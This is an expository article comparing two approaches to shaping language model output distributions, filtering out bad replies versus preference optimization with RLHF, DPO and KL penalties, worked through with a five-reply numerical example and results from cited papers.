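# Removing only bad outputs or sharpening the whole distribution: two ways of controlling what language models say

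## What an output distribution is and what counts as its tail

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible reply. Developers want to keep some replies from ever reaching users, such as working instructions for a weapon or gibberish. Some methods are meant to remove only the bad replies and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a separate program can check each reply and block those it judges harmful. Other methods train the model towards replies that score well with human raters or an automatic grader. This makes bad replies rarer, but it also makes acceptable replies rarer if they score slightly lower than others. That doesn't matter for a sum with one right answer, but when the prompt asks for a story or a joke, people may have wanted some of the replies that were lost.

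### From tokens to whole replies

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a stored list of replies. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes the last step in computing the probabilities for the next token. The network multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. In sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws the token that marks the end.

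The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 has probability 0.10. The output distribution is the set of these products, one for each possible reply to the prompt, and they add up to 1. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion, so at realistic lengths even the blandest reply is improbable.

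Temperature is a common control on sampling. The software divides every logit by a number t before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. Setting t = 1 changes nothing, t = 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, and a t near zero puts almost all the probability on the top token. Citing earlier studies, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) notes that lower temperatures tend to improve the text but make it less varied.

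Squaring the probability of every token has a different effect from squaring the probability of every reply, as Karan and Du (2025) show with a proof and a small example in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Suppose that a reply has two tokens, and that the possible replies are ab with weight 0.40 and ba and bb with weight 0.25 each. (The weights add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.) Squaring the weights of complete replies raises ab from 44% to 56%. A token-level temperature of 0.5 first compares a, at 0.40, with b, at 0.50, so it favours b and lowers ab to 39%, although ab is the most likely reply. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, call squaring the weights of complete replies sequence-level and applying the temperature to each token token-level. The two operations give the same result when each reply is a single choice.

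### Before and after post-training

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text but has not yet been trained on instructions, preferences or refusals. Its output distribution roughly matches what tended to follow similar prompts in that text.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good replies. Next comes preference optimization, which uses comparisons or scores of replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards replies with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.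 For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check of the answer as the reward.

Much, but not all, of a model's tendency to refuse comes from these later stages. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that instruction-tuned models decline to explain how to make explosives, while base models might not. It also cites evidence that base models refuse some harmful requests.

### Five replies and their entropy

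In this example, a model has five possible replies to a prompt, A to E, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Replies A to D are acceptable, and only E is harmful. Each reply counts as a single choice, so the complication about tokens doesn't arise.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The surprise of a reply is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprise, with each reply counted as often as it occurs:

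0.40 × 0.916 + 0.30 × 1.204 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.10 × 2.303 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 1.392 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Exponentiating gives a more readable number. Since e to the power 1.392 is about 4.0, these five uneven replies are as varied as four equally likely ones.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied the same conversion to the average entropy per token to get an effective number of next tokens. They compared base models, mainly from the Llama family, with their post-trained counterparts and found that this number was two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Entropy alone doesn't show whether the missing options were bad.

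### Improbable, low-quality and harmful replies

Writers on language models use "tail" for replies that a model rarely gives, replies that are poor, and replies that do harm. These are different properties, though they are easy to confuse in Reply E, which is both improbable and harmful.

Holtzman and colleagues treated improbable tokens as bad ones, with good practical reason. When they sampled freely from GPT-2, a 2019 model, they got incoherent text, which they blamed on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together are sampled too often. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

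Finlayson and colleagues later proved a limited guarantee for cut-offs of this kind. If a model never understates the log-probability of a token by more than δ, then every token with a probability above 1 − exp(−δ) could appear at that point in real text. Being possible in real text is a weak condition, because real text contains threats and recipes for explosives. They also identify the approach's basic limit, which is that no threshold can drop a poor token and keep a good one when the model gives the poor token more probability.

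Truncation also rules out tokens that appear in good text. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how many of the writers' tokens common cut-offs would have excluded. Keeping only the ten likeliest tokens ruled out about 18% of the writers' choices. Keeping fifty, or using nucleus sampling with a total probability of 0.9, ruled out about 8%. Across the rules they tried, the share of human choices lost was close to the share of probability removed. This casts doubt on the idea that the low end is mostly junk, though Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an aggregate match does not prove the models are well calibrated.

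The most likely sentences are not reliably good either. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences of varying likelihood under a model. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point, then fell for the most likely sentences. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) places good text at about the model's average surprise, or entropy.

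A rare but excellent line of verse is in the tail if "tail" means improbable text, but not if it means poor or harmful text. The closest evidence comes from prose. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of professional short stories and compared each author's next sentence with the model's own. The author's sentence typically had two to four times as much surprise per token. Doubling the surprise means squaring the probability, so if the model's sentence has a probability of 0.5 per token, the author's has 0.25 or less. Some of this gap is expected because a model assigns high probability to its own samples, but Sui still found a gap using measures meant to correct for this. Higher surprise went with higher ratings of quality, with diminishing returns at the extreme. A rule that removes improbable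 text would therefore remove a good deal of the professional writing first.

A common but false answer is the reverse case, since it is poor but probable. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called false answers "imitative falsehoods" if they have a high likelihood on a model's training text. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer models also repeat errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled answers from two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers agreed rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

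Sampling more often and taking a vote does not solve this problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, extra samples make it more likely to win. If reply A were false, a vote over five hundred samples would return it almost every time.

The same arithmetic can help a user when the most likely answer is correct. That answer can still be less likely than all the wrong ones combined, as A would be at 0.40 against 0.60, and moving probability towards it makes a correct response more likely. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that a mathematics model scored 66.8% on 250 problems with one ordinary sample, and 79.2% when a sampler drew approximately from the distribution of complete answers raised to a power.

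For some harmful requests, a harmful reply is the most likely one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an openly available instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of a benchmark of harmful requests. That figure is a rate over many prompts, not a probability on any one of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmful replies lie only in the tail of the distribution. Suppose that on some prompt a harmful reply has probability 0.70 and a refusal has probability 0.30. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely harmful replies rarer, but in this case it makes the harmful reply more common.

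So the harmful tail must mean the replies judged harmful, whatever their probability. That judgement has to come from outside the output distribution, and it also depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good system should consistently withhold dangerous dosages but vary the treatments it mentions.

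### What a lower temperature does to the five replies

Lowering the temperature works best when the harmful reply is also the least likely, as in the original example. Squaring the five probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their total, 0.285, gives the column for temperature 0.5. The last column is calculated the same way, using fourth powers.

| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.25 |
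|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.746 |
| B, acceptable | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.236 |
| C, acceptable | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| D, acceptable | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| E, harmful | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |

At temperature 0.5, the harmful reply E still appears about nine times in a thousand. D, which was acceptable, loses almost two thirds of its probability, and C loses nearly half. More than three quarters of the probability that moves comes from C and D, and the rest comes from E. A temperature of 0.25 makes E very rare, at about one reply in 5,500, but D nearly disappears too. Sharpening is any change that, like this one, moves probability from less favoured acceptable replies to more favoured ones. Lowering the temperature moves probability toward replies that were already likely, while preference optimization moves it toward replies that score well.

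The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is the KL divergence. For each reply, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results. From temperature 1 to temperature 0.5 this gives

0.1903 + 0.0162 − 0.0507 − 0.0367 − 0.0153 = 0.104 nats.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Weighting by the old probabilities and putting the old distribution on top of the fraction gives 0.137 instead of 0.104. Two identical distributions give zero in either order. The divergence doesn't depend on which replies are harmful, so it would still be 0.104 if D were the dangerous reply and E a harmless one.

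In a better outcome for this prompt, E would disappear and A would be four times as likely as D, as it was at the start. This is the filtered distribution. Can a method remove the bad replies without changing the relative odds of the others, and do the methods developers use do this?

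## Removing bad outputs while keeping the odds among the rest

Removing E from the five replies leaves A to D with a combined probability of 0.95. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.95 brings the total back to 1 and gives 0.421, 0.316, 0.158 and 0.105. A is still four times as likely as D.

The general rule works the same way. Write a(y) for the probability of reply y under the starting model, and A₁ for the acceptance rate, which is the combined probability of all the acceptable replies. The filtered distribution p* is then

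p*(y) = a(y) / A₁ if y is acceptable, and p*(y) = 0 if y is bad.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every acceptable reply by the same factor, 1/A₁, so the odds between any two of them can't change. Benign variety, the spread over acceptable replies only, can't change either. Among replies A to D, the starting and filtered distributions are both as varied as about 3.5 equally likely replies. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that figure to 2.7.

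### The closest distribution without bad replies

Many other distributions avoid E. A model could always answer A, for example, or it could give all of E's probability to A and leave the rest alone. Among all of these, the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the start, with the new distribution first as in the temperature example. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Let q be any distribution that gives bad replies no probability. Every reply that q can produce is then acceptable, so a(y) = A₁ × p*(y) for each of them. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

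KL(q, a) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / a(y)]

= Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p*(y)] + ln(1/A₁)

= KL(q, p*) − ln A₁.

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*. So p* is the unique minimizer, and its divergence from the starting distribution is −ln A₁.

For the five replies, filtering out E gives the minimum divergence, −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. Always answering A gives 0.916 nats. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.104, about twice as much as the filter, and doesn't get rid of E. Giving all of E's probability to A changes the odds among the remaining replies, yet its divergence is 0.053, barely more than the minimum. When bad replies are rare, a small divergence is therefore weak evidence that a method has kept the odds among the others.

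### The cost when bad replies are common

Getting one acceptable reply takes 1/A₁ samples on average, where A₁ is the acceptance rate. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out that this rate is also the number needed to rescale the filtered distribution, so anyone can estimate that number by sampling from the starting model and measuring the fraction of replies that pass.

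Dymetman also gives a formula for incomplete removal. If a share μ of the new distribution must be acceptable, the smallest possible divergence is μ ln(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − A₁)]. The last column below uses μ = 0.99, which leaves one bad reply in a hundred.

| Acceptance rate at the start | Average samples per acceptable reply | Cost of removing all bad replies (nats) | Cost of leaving 1 in 100 (nats) |
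|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.605 | 4.503 |

In the first row, lowering E from 5% to 1% accounts for slightly less than half of the KL divergence, and removing the last percentage point accounts for the rest.

Removal preserves the odds among the acceptable replies as fully in the bottom row as in the top one. The divergence in the bottom row is high, at 4.6 nats, because the starting model was almost always wrong. A developer who capped the divergence at 1 nat to protect variety would rule out complete removal in that case, even though it loses none of the variety among the acceptable replies.

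### From information geometry to language models

The mathematics is older than language models. Dymetman identifies the filtered distribution as an I-projection, the member of a set of distributions that is closest to a given distribution by KL divergence, citing a 1975 paper by Csiszár. He credits its use with language models to *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021), which trained models towards a distribution where every reply meets a stated condition. He is describing his own line of research. Kruszewski and colleagues give the same credit, though he has also written with them.

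Korbak and colleagues (2022) connected this work to reinforcement learning. Developers often reward a model for good replies and subtract a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the starting model. Dymetman recounts, as do Kruszewski and colleagues, that maximizing this combined score amounts to moving the model towards the tilted distribution, in which each starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

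If the reward is 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for a bad one, all acceptable replies get the same multiplier, so their odds relative to one another don't change. With β = 0.5, E falls from 5% to 0.7%, and with β = 0.1 it falls to about two in a million. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution approaches the filtered one as β goes to zero. Dymetman adds that the KL divergence also goes to zero if the filtered distribution is the first argument. With the arguments reversed, it is infinite for every β above zero, because the tilted distribution always gives bad replies some probability. In theory, then, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward has nearly the same target as a filter.

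### Four premises

The case for targeted removal rests on four premises:

1. Someone can define the set of bad replies.
2. A person or a program can recognize those replies with few errors.
3. The removed probability returns to the other replies in proportion to what they had.
4. A practical method reaches this target.

If all four are true, the bad replies disappear and benign variety stays exactly as it was.

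Defining the bad set requires a rule that classifies every reply the model could write to the prompt as bad or not. In some fields a program supplies the rule. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, give the example of formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, which either compile or don't. Kruszewski and colleagues use Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs. No such program exists for harm, so a written policy has to define the bad set, and it has to cover requests that its writers never thought of.

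The lower the acceptance rate, the fewer bad replies a filter can miss before they make up a large share of the output. Suppose a filter passes every acceptable reply but misses one bad reply in a hundred. If 95% of the starting replies are acceptable, bad ones make up about 0.05% of what gets through. If only 1% are acceptable, the same filter lets through almost as many bad replies as good ones. A filter that wrongly blocks a tenth of all acceptable replies at random wastes samples but doesn't change the odds among them. If the replies it wrongly blocks are mostly D, however, D becomes rarer. The premise therefore holds only if the filter misses few bad replies relative to the acceptance rate, and its false alarms are either rare or spread evenly over the acceptable replies.

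Checking that a distribution contains few bad outputs also takes many judgements. Hanneke and colleagues note that the number needed is inversely proportional to the share of bad outputs one will tolerate. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replies are bad, one needs about 300 samples in a row without a bad one.

Removing bad replies doesn't by itself preserve the relative odds of the rest, so a method needs another way to keep them. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which makes no false statements but is useless. Dymetman makes the same point about training. If every acceptable reply earns a reward of 1 and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model that always gives the same acceptable reply scores as well as the filtered distribution.

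Showing a fixed refusal message whenever the model produces E is a milder departure. A to D keep their original probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so the odds among them don't change. But one user in twenty gets a refusal when a second draw would almost always have produced an acceptable reply.

Given a perfect filter, we can reach the target exactly by drawing replies from the starting model until one is acceptable and returning that one. Each draw is acceptable with probability A₁ and is a particular acceptable reply y with probability a(y), so this method returns y with probability a(y)/A₁. It takes about one draw on average when the acceptance rate is 0.95, and 100 when it is 0.01. Training a model to produce the filtered distribution without a filter is harder, and Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks, no model that writes token by token can match that distribution.

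### What examples of bad outputs add

Developers could instead try to avoid bad outputs by training only on good text. Learning theorists have studied why this tends to fail and how much it helps to have examples of bad outputs.

Hanneke and colleagues imagine a body of text that combines poems by four-year-olds with papers from a leading mathematics journal. A model can pick up the style of the papers without producing valid proofs, and nothing in the text marks its imitations as wrong. So they give the learner an oracle, a source of correct answers about whether any given output is invalid. The learner has to find a distribution that almost never produces invalid outputs and fits the data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in some chosen family.

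The problem is harder if the result has to belong to that family, because the number of questions to the oracle can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the simplest illustration, every model in the family outputs 0 half the time and some other number the rest of the time, and only one of those other numbers is valid. Finding it means searching the whole range. A model from outside the family could output 0 every time, which is always valid and fits the data perfectly, since the data contain only zeros.

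Without that restriction, a polynomial number of questions is enough. The algorithm fits the best model that excludes every known bad output, samples from it, asks the oracle about the samples and adds any new bad ones to the list. If many rounds pass without a batch free of bad outputs, it picks one round's model at random and keeps only the outputs that some later model could also produce. The later models were fitted to exclude a longer list of bad outputs, so this screens out most of what is still invalid. The algorithm replaces everything it screens out with a single output known to be valid, so the removed probability is not shared among the remaining outputs in proportion to their existing probabilities. The guarantee covers validity and overall fit. A developer who wanted to keep the odds would have to draw again whenever an output was screened out.

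These are worst-case results. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes two easier situations. In the first, the family contains the true distribution and all the training data are valid. With enough data, ordinary fitting then gives an almost entirely valid model without any questions to the oracle. In the second, the boundary between valid and invalid outputs is simple enough to learn. The learner fits a model, estimates where the valid region lies and restricts the model to it. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the boundary, as long as the well-fitting models already produce valid outputs a reasonable share of the time. This is encouraging for rules like "the code must compile", but less so for preventing harm, where the boundary may be complex.

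Kalavasis and colleagues study the conflict between validity and variety. In their setting, the valid texts form an infinite set, and the learner knows only that this set is on a list of candidates. The learner sees more and more valid examples, and succeeds if its model can eventually generate every valid text it hasn't seen, which they call breadth, and nothing invalid. They prove that for most lists of candidates, no model that writes token by token can achieve both validity and breadth. Much of the difficulty comes from larger sets that contain the true one. Every harmless joke also belongs to the set of all jokes, so seeing more harmless jokes never rules out the larger set. Always guessing the smaller set doesn't solve the problem when there are infinitely many candidates. A single joke marked as unacceptable does rule out the larger set. With such negative examples, validity and breadth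 are achievable together for every countable list, which follows from work Gold published in 1967.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback in post-training can reduce false outputs while limiting the loss of variety. That hope is reasonable, but the theorem supports only part of it. A model has breadth in their sense if it can produce every valid text, however rarely, so reply D would count even at a probability of one in a billion. The theorem shows that information about bad outputs can be necessary, but it does not establish whether the odds among good outputs stay the same.

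Later work in the same framework quantifies the trade-off. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every level of coverage and every permitted error rate, some collection of candidates lets a learner achieve that combination but no stricter one. It is still an open question when permitting more errors would allow more coverage. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) extends the framework to safety and proves that safe identification, its version of working out exactly which set the examples come from, is impossible in its model.

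### Limits of the filtered distribution as a goal

Even if all four premises hold, a developer may not want the filtered distribution. Because it is the clean distribution closest to the starting model, it keeps that model's other flaws. If the starting point is the five replies at a temperature of 0.25, where A is 256 times as likely as D, the filter removes E, which was already rare, and leaves the 256 to 1 ratio unchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues are right that the filtered distribution keeps all the diversity of the original model, but filtering can't add any. Yang and colleagues found far fewer effective next tokens after post-training, so filtering a post-trained model may preserve a distribution that is already narrow. Filtering a base model would keep more variety, though probably at a lower acceptance rate.

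The yes-or-no judgement works poorly for qualities that come in degrees. If raters score replies from 0 to 100 and the developer sets the bar at 50, a reply that scores 51 keeps its full share and one that scores 49 is removed, even though the raters might swap the scores on another day. Hanneke and colleagues show that a version of their method still works when outputs can be partly invalid. But that version limits the average invalidity, and an average of 5% could mean that every reply is slightly flawed or that one in twenty is worthless.

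Filtering also doesn't favor good replies over mediocre but acceptable ones. If A is a dull joke and D is a very good one, removing E raises the probability of each by about 5%, and users still see the dull joke four times as often as the good one. This hardly matters for a proof checker, because a proof is either valid or it isn't. For most other requests, people care which of the acceptable replies they get, and a developer who wants D to come up more often has to change the odds among them.

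## Why preference optimization concentrates the whole distribution

Preference optimization scores acceptable replies as well as bad ones, and training moves probability towards whatever scores higher. The objective therefore directly makes acceptable replies with middling scores rarer, and a short derivation shows by how much.

### From comparisons to a reward

To train the reward model in RLHF, developers show human raters pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater's choice between replies y and y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

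P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

If two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A reward gap of 0.2 gives the higher-reward response a 55% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance. Developers train the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, each training step raises the probability of replies that score above average. With no other constraint, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring reply every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. The reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a model that only maximizes reward never gives the second.

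The KL penalty, with strength β, counteracts this. With a for the starting distribution, as before, and q for the new one, training tries to maximize

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q, a).

### Deriving the tilted distribution

The distribution that maximizes J is the tilted distribution t:

t(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[t(y)/a(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into J gives

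J(q) = β ln Z + β Σ q(y) ln[t(y)/a(y)] − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/a(y)]

= β ln Z − β KL(q, t).

The first term is the same for every q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals t. The unique optimum is therefore the tilted distribution t, which *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) calls the "tilted target distribution". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that training with this penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, so we can work out how varied the target is before training starts. A real model may fail to reach the target, for instance because it can't represent that distribution.

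Suppose the reward model scores replies A to E at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and β = 0.2. The last column instead uses a reward of 1 for every acceptable reply and 0 for E.

| Reply | Start | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Tilted, graded reward | Tilted, yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.400 | 1.0 | 148.4 | 0.746 | 0.421 |
| B, acceptable | 0.300 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 0.206 | 0.316 |
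| C, acceptable | 0.150 | 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.038 | 0.158 |
| D, acceptable | 0.100 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| E, harmful | 0.050 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

With graded scores, E nearly disappears, but D loses nine tenths of its probability even though it was acceptable. The odds of A over D rise from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1. Replies A to D are now as varied as about two equally likely replies, down from 3.5. The KL divergence from the start is

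0.4654 − 0.0775 − 0.0521 − 0.0221 − 0.0028 = 0.311 nats,

about six times the cost of filtering out E.

Changing β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 1, E still appears in 2.2% of replies, and D has lost a third of its probability. At β = 0.1, E appears in only five replies in a million, but D appears in only one in 1,800. The reward gap is 0.6 between A and D and 0.4 between D and E, so any β that makes E rarer relative to D makes D rarer relative to A by a larger factor.

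### The same optimum in DPO

DPO relies on the step in the derivation that solved for the reward. If the model in training were already the tilted distribution for some reward, that reward would be β ln[q(y)/a(y)] plus a constant. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, explain, the constant cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison between a winner w and a loser l:

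loss = −ln σ(β ln[q(w)/a(w)] − β ln[q(l)/a(l)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Before training, q equals a, so the DPO loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. If β = 0.2 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to about 0.564. The loss depends only on probability ratios, so training can lower it by reducing the loser's probability without raising the winner's. DPO doesn't need fresh samples from the model during training. With enough comparisons and an exact fit, it has the same optimum as RLHF, so it sharpens the distribution in the same way.

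Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO can damage replies that needed no improvement. Suppose the starting model already reflects human preferences perfectly on some prompts and poorly on others. Under mild assumptions about the data, minimizing the DPO loss can't improve the model on the second group without moving it away from the ideal distribution on the first. The same holds for a broad family of related losses. They trace this to the penalty, which has the same strength on every prompt.

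### Yes-or-no rewards

With a yes-or-no reward (last column of the table), the odds among acceptable replies stay the same, and E becomes slightly rarer than with graded scores. So at the optimum, all the sharpening in this example comes from score differences among acceptable replies.

GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a drawback, because a correct but unusual proof never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one, whatever the value of β. It is an advantage for someone who wants to remove bad replies and change nothing else.

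In practice, training on equal rewards can narrow a model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With the standard penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum can explain this narrowing only if the starting odds were already extreme.

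Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. For a model with one adjustable logit per outcome, trained on expected reward with no KL penalty, they prove that the log-odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference in their update signals. An outcome's update signal is its probability times its reward minus the current average reward, with the subtraction done first.

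In the five-reply example with yes-or-no rewards, the average reward starts at 0.95, so replies A to D each exceed it by 0.05. A's signal is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and D's is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so A becomes more likely relative to D although both receive the same reward. By the time E's probability has fallen from 5% to 0.05%, the odds of A over D have risen from 4 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem covers only expected reward without a KL penalty, although they describe collapse as inevitable even with one. With a penalty, the same idealized training would eventually settle at the tilted distribution and restore the 4 to 1 odds. But if the penalty is weak, this happens slowly, and developers may stop training long before then.

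Ordinary DPO pairs compare a success with a failure, so they give the model no target for dividing probability among several successes. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, add comparisons between pairs of successes, each with target odds. One setting preserves the starting model's odds among the successes, as a filter would, while the default setting makes those odds more even. In tests with a small model on grid-world navigation and online shopping, the default setting gave the best combination of success and varied solutions among the methods they compared.

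### Small score differences and majority preferences

Dividing one tilted probability by another removes Z and leaves the formula at the centre of GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis:

ln[t(y)/t(y′)] = ln[a(y)/a(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β.

Preference optimization multiplies the relative probability of two replies by the exponential of their reward gap divided by β. If two replies start out equally likely, a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, makes the higher-scoring one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A reward model's score can easily be off by 0.1, so that reply may be favored only because of noise in the scores.

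The formula also gives the value of β at which a rare, better reply overtakes a common, worse one. In one of their examples, the common reply has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The rare reply is more likely only when β is below that value.

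*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from how raters divide. It proves that if a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the optimal probability of y is proportional to its starting probability times p to the power 1/β. β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so the raters' shares are raised to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose two outputs start with equal probabilities. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 preference between them becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. If they are synonyms and 55% of raters prefer one, the model uses it 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01.

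This restates GX-Chen and colleagues' result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals p/(1 − p), so both formulas multiply the starting odds by the same amount. In the five-reply example, the reward gap of 0.6 between A and D means that only 65% of raters would prefer A to D, yet this is enough to raise the odds of A over D twentyfold.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for favouring the majority, which is slightly misleading, since the majority's reply would take everything if there were no penalty. Their more precise point is that the penalty combines two things. Written out,

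−β KL(q, a) = β × (entropy of q) + β Σ q(y) ln a(y).

The entropy term rewards variety, and the cross-entropy term rewards replies that were likely under the starting model. Since β multiplies both, lowering β to let the model move further from its starting point also lowers the reward for variety.

Xiao and colleagues focus on the cross-entropy term. If raters split evenly between A and D, the two have equal rewards and the optimum keeps A four times as likely as D, preserving the starting model's bias. They prove that this happens even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. In some cases the bias grows until a minority's preferred reply has essentially no probability, which they call preference collapse.

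The penalty prevents complete collapse, but it can leave a reply with almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that if every reply has some probability at the start, every reply keeps some at the optimum. In Slocum and colleagues' 80–20 example, the minority's reply keeps a probability of only one in a million.

Researchers disagree about whether reversing the KL divergence would help. Standard training uses KL(q, a), often called the reverse direction, which many regard as "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on a few likely outputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the focus on this version has led researchers to overlook other divergences that might preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more. They show that the optimum for a penalty of β KL(a, q),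 the forward direction, is β a(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For the five replies at β = 0.2, this gives probabilities of 0.712, 0.192, 0.059, 0.028 and 0.009. D is three times as likely as under the standard penalty, though it has still lost most of its original probability, and the harmful reply E is fourteen times as likely as under the standard penalty. In this case the forward penalty reduces the probability of every low-scoring reply less than the standard penalty does, including the reply the developer wants to remove.

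These theorems describe the optimum and assume that training reaches it, so they don't show how much variety a trained model has lost. In GX-Chen and colleagues' own test on open-ended chat, two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the average number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, but both drops are within the margin of error.

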